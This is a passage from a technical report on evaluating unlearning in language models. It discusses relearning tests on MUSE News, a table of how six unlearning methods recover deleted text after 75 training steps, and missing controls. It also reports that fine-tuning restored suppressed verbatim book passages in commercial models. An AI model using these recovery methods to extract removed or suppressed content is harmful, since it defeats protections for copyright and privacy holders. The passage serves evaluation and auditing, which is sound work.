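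The relearning scores may be high simply because the models had little to recover. In the same paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the original model had a ROUGE-L of 0.242 on the forget set and the retrained model 0.207. On a separate set of questions about the same people, the original model chose the right option 27 percent of the time and the retrained model 40 percent. If training on the forget set taught the original model so little, there is no reason to expect an unlearned version of it to relearn faster than the retrained model, and even a poor measure would look robust. The AUC can still be high, because small differences are enough if most of them go in the right direction.

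This result is therefore compatible with the earlier ones. It supports the narrower conclusion that overlap scores can identify which models have seen a set of answers when the wording of those answers stays much the same. It provides little evidence about whether the scores can detect a well-learned passage that unlearning has suppressed.

### Verbatim text after 75 steps

For long passages, the most direct evidence about robustness comes from Reisizadeh and colleagues, who tested relearning on MUSE News. They took models unlearned with six methods and trained each on a small part of the forget set for 75 steps, with four pieces of text per step. The table gives the scores for continuing the deleted articles (VerbMem) and answering questions about them (KnowMem). Before unlearning, the original model scored 56.3 on VerbMem and 63.7 on KnowMem.

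| Method | Wording before | Wording after | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

After a little training, NPO's score for wording rose from 0.3 to 41.5, and SURE's from 0.0 to 39.5. An n-gram test before this relearning would have found almost nothing in either model. The scores for answers rose by 11 points at most, partly because they had never fallen as far.

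However, the 41.5 doesn't measure how much text NPO failed to remove, because models also learn new text during relearning. After 75 steps, the models treated with gradient difference and SimNPO scored 73.2 and 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3. They can't have recovered more than the original model could produce, so some of the increase must be new learning. If the articles used for relearning are also among those scored, part of the increase may be the models reproducing text they were just trained on.

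NPO started at 0.3, far below the 20.8 that the retrained model scored in the original MUSE experiments, so roughly the first 20 points of its rise could be a return to ordinary English rather than learning.

Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report the control that would settle the matter, a retrained model given the same 75 steps on the same articles. If the retrained model's score rose from about 21 to 25, NPO's 41.5 would be strong evidence that the deleted wording had survived unlearning. If it rose to 40, there would be hardly any evidence of that. The tester should compare the two models' final scores rather than their gains, since a suppressed model starts from an abnormally low point.

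Keeping the relearning text separate from the test also helps, as in the ferry example, where the extra paragraphs never mentioned the goats or the piano. Chen and colleagues recommend this separation in their description of relearning attacks. They also recommend giving the retrained model the same training budget and measuring recovery at several budgets. Any model will learn to reproduce the deleted text after enough training on it, so the early steps are more informative.

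The differences between methods are still informative without the control, because all six models had the same further training. PARS, which trains a model to make probes of its hidden states fail, reached 26.8. That is 35 percent lower than the result for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 61 percent. PARS may have removed more of the articles' wording, or it may have made the model slower to learn any text. A test on unrelated new articles could distinguish these explanations.

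Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training also brought back long verbatim passages in commercial models that companies had trained not to reproduce books. Before the further training, these models had produced almost none. They had not undergone unlearning, so the finding is evidence about suppression in general, not about any particular unlearning method.

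Relearning and compression tests require access to the weights, which an outside auditor may not have, and relearning also takes extra computation for every model tested. For these reasons, Dorna and colleagues suggest using less computationally demanding measures during development and saving relearning and compression for a final check before release. An n-gram test can be one of those development measures if the developer keeps working on the model after a match and runs the other two tests when there is no match.
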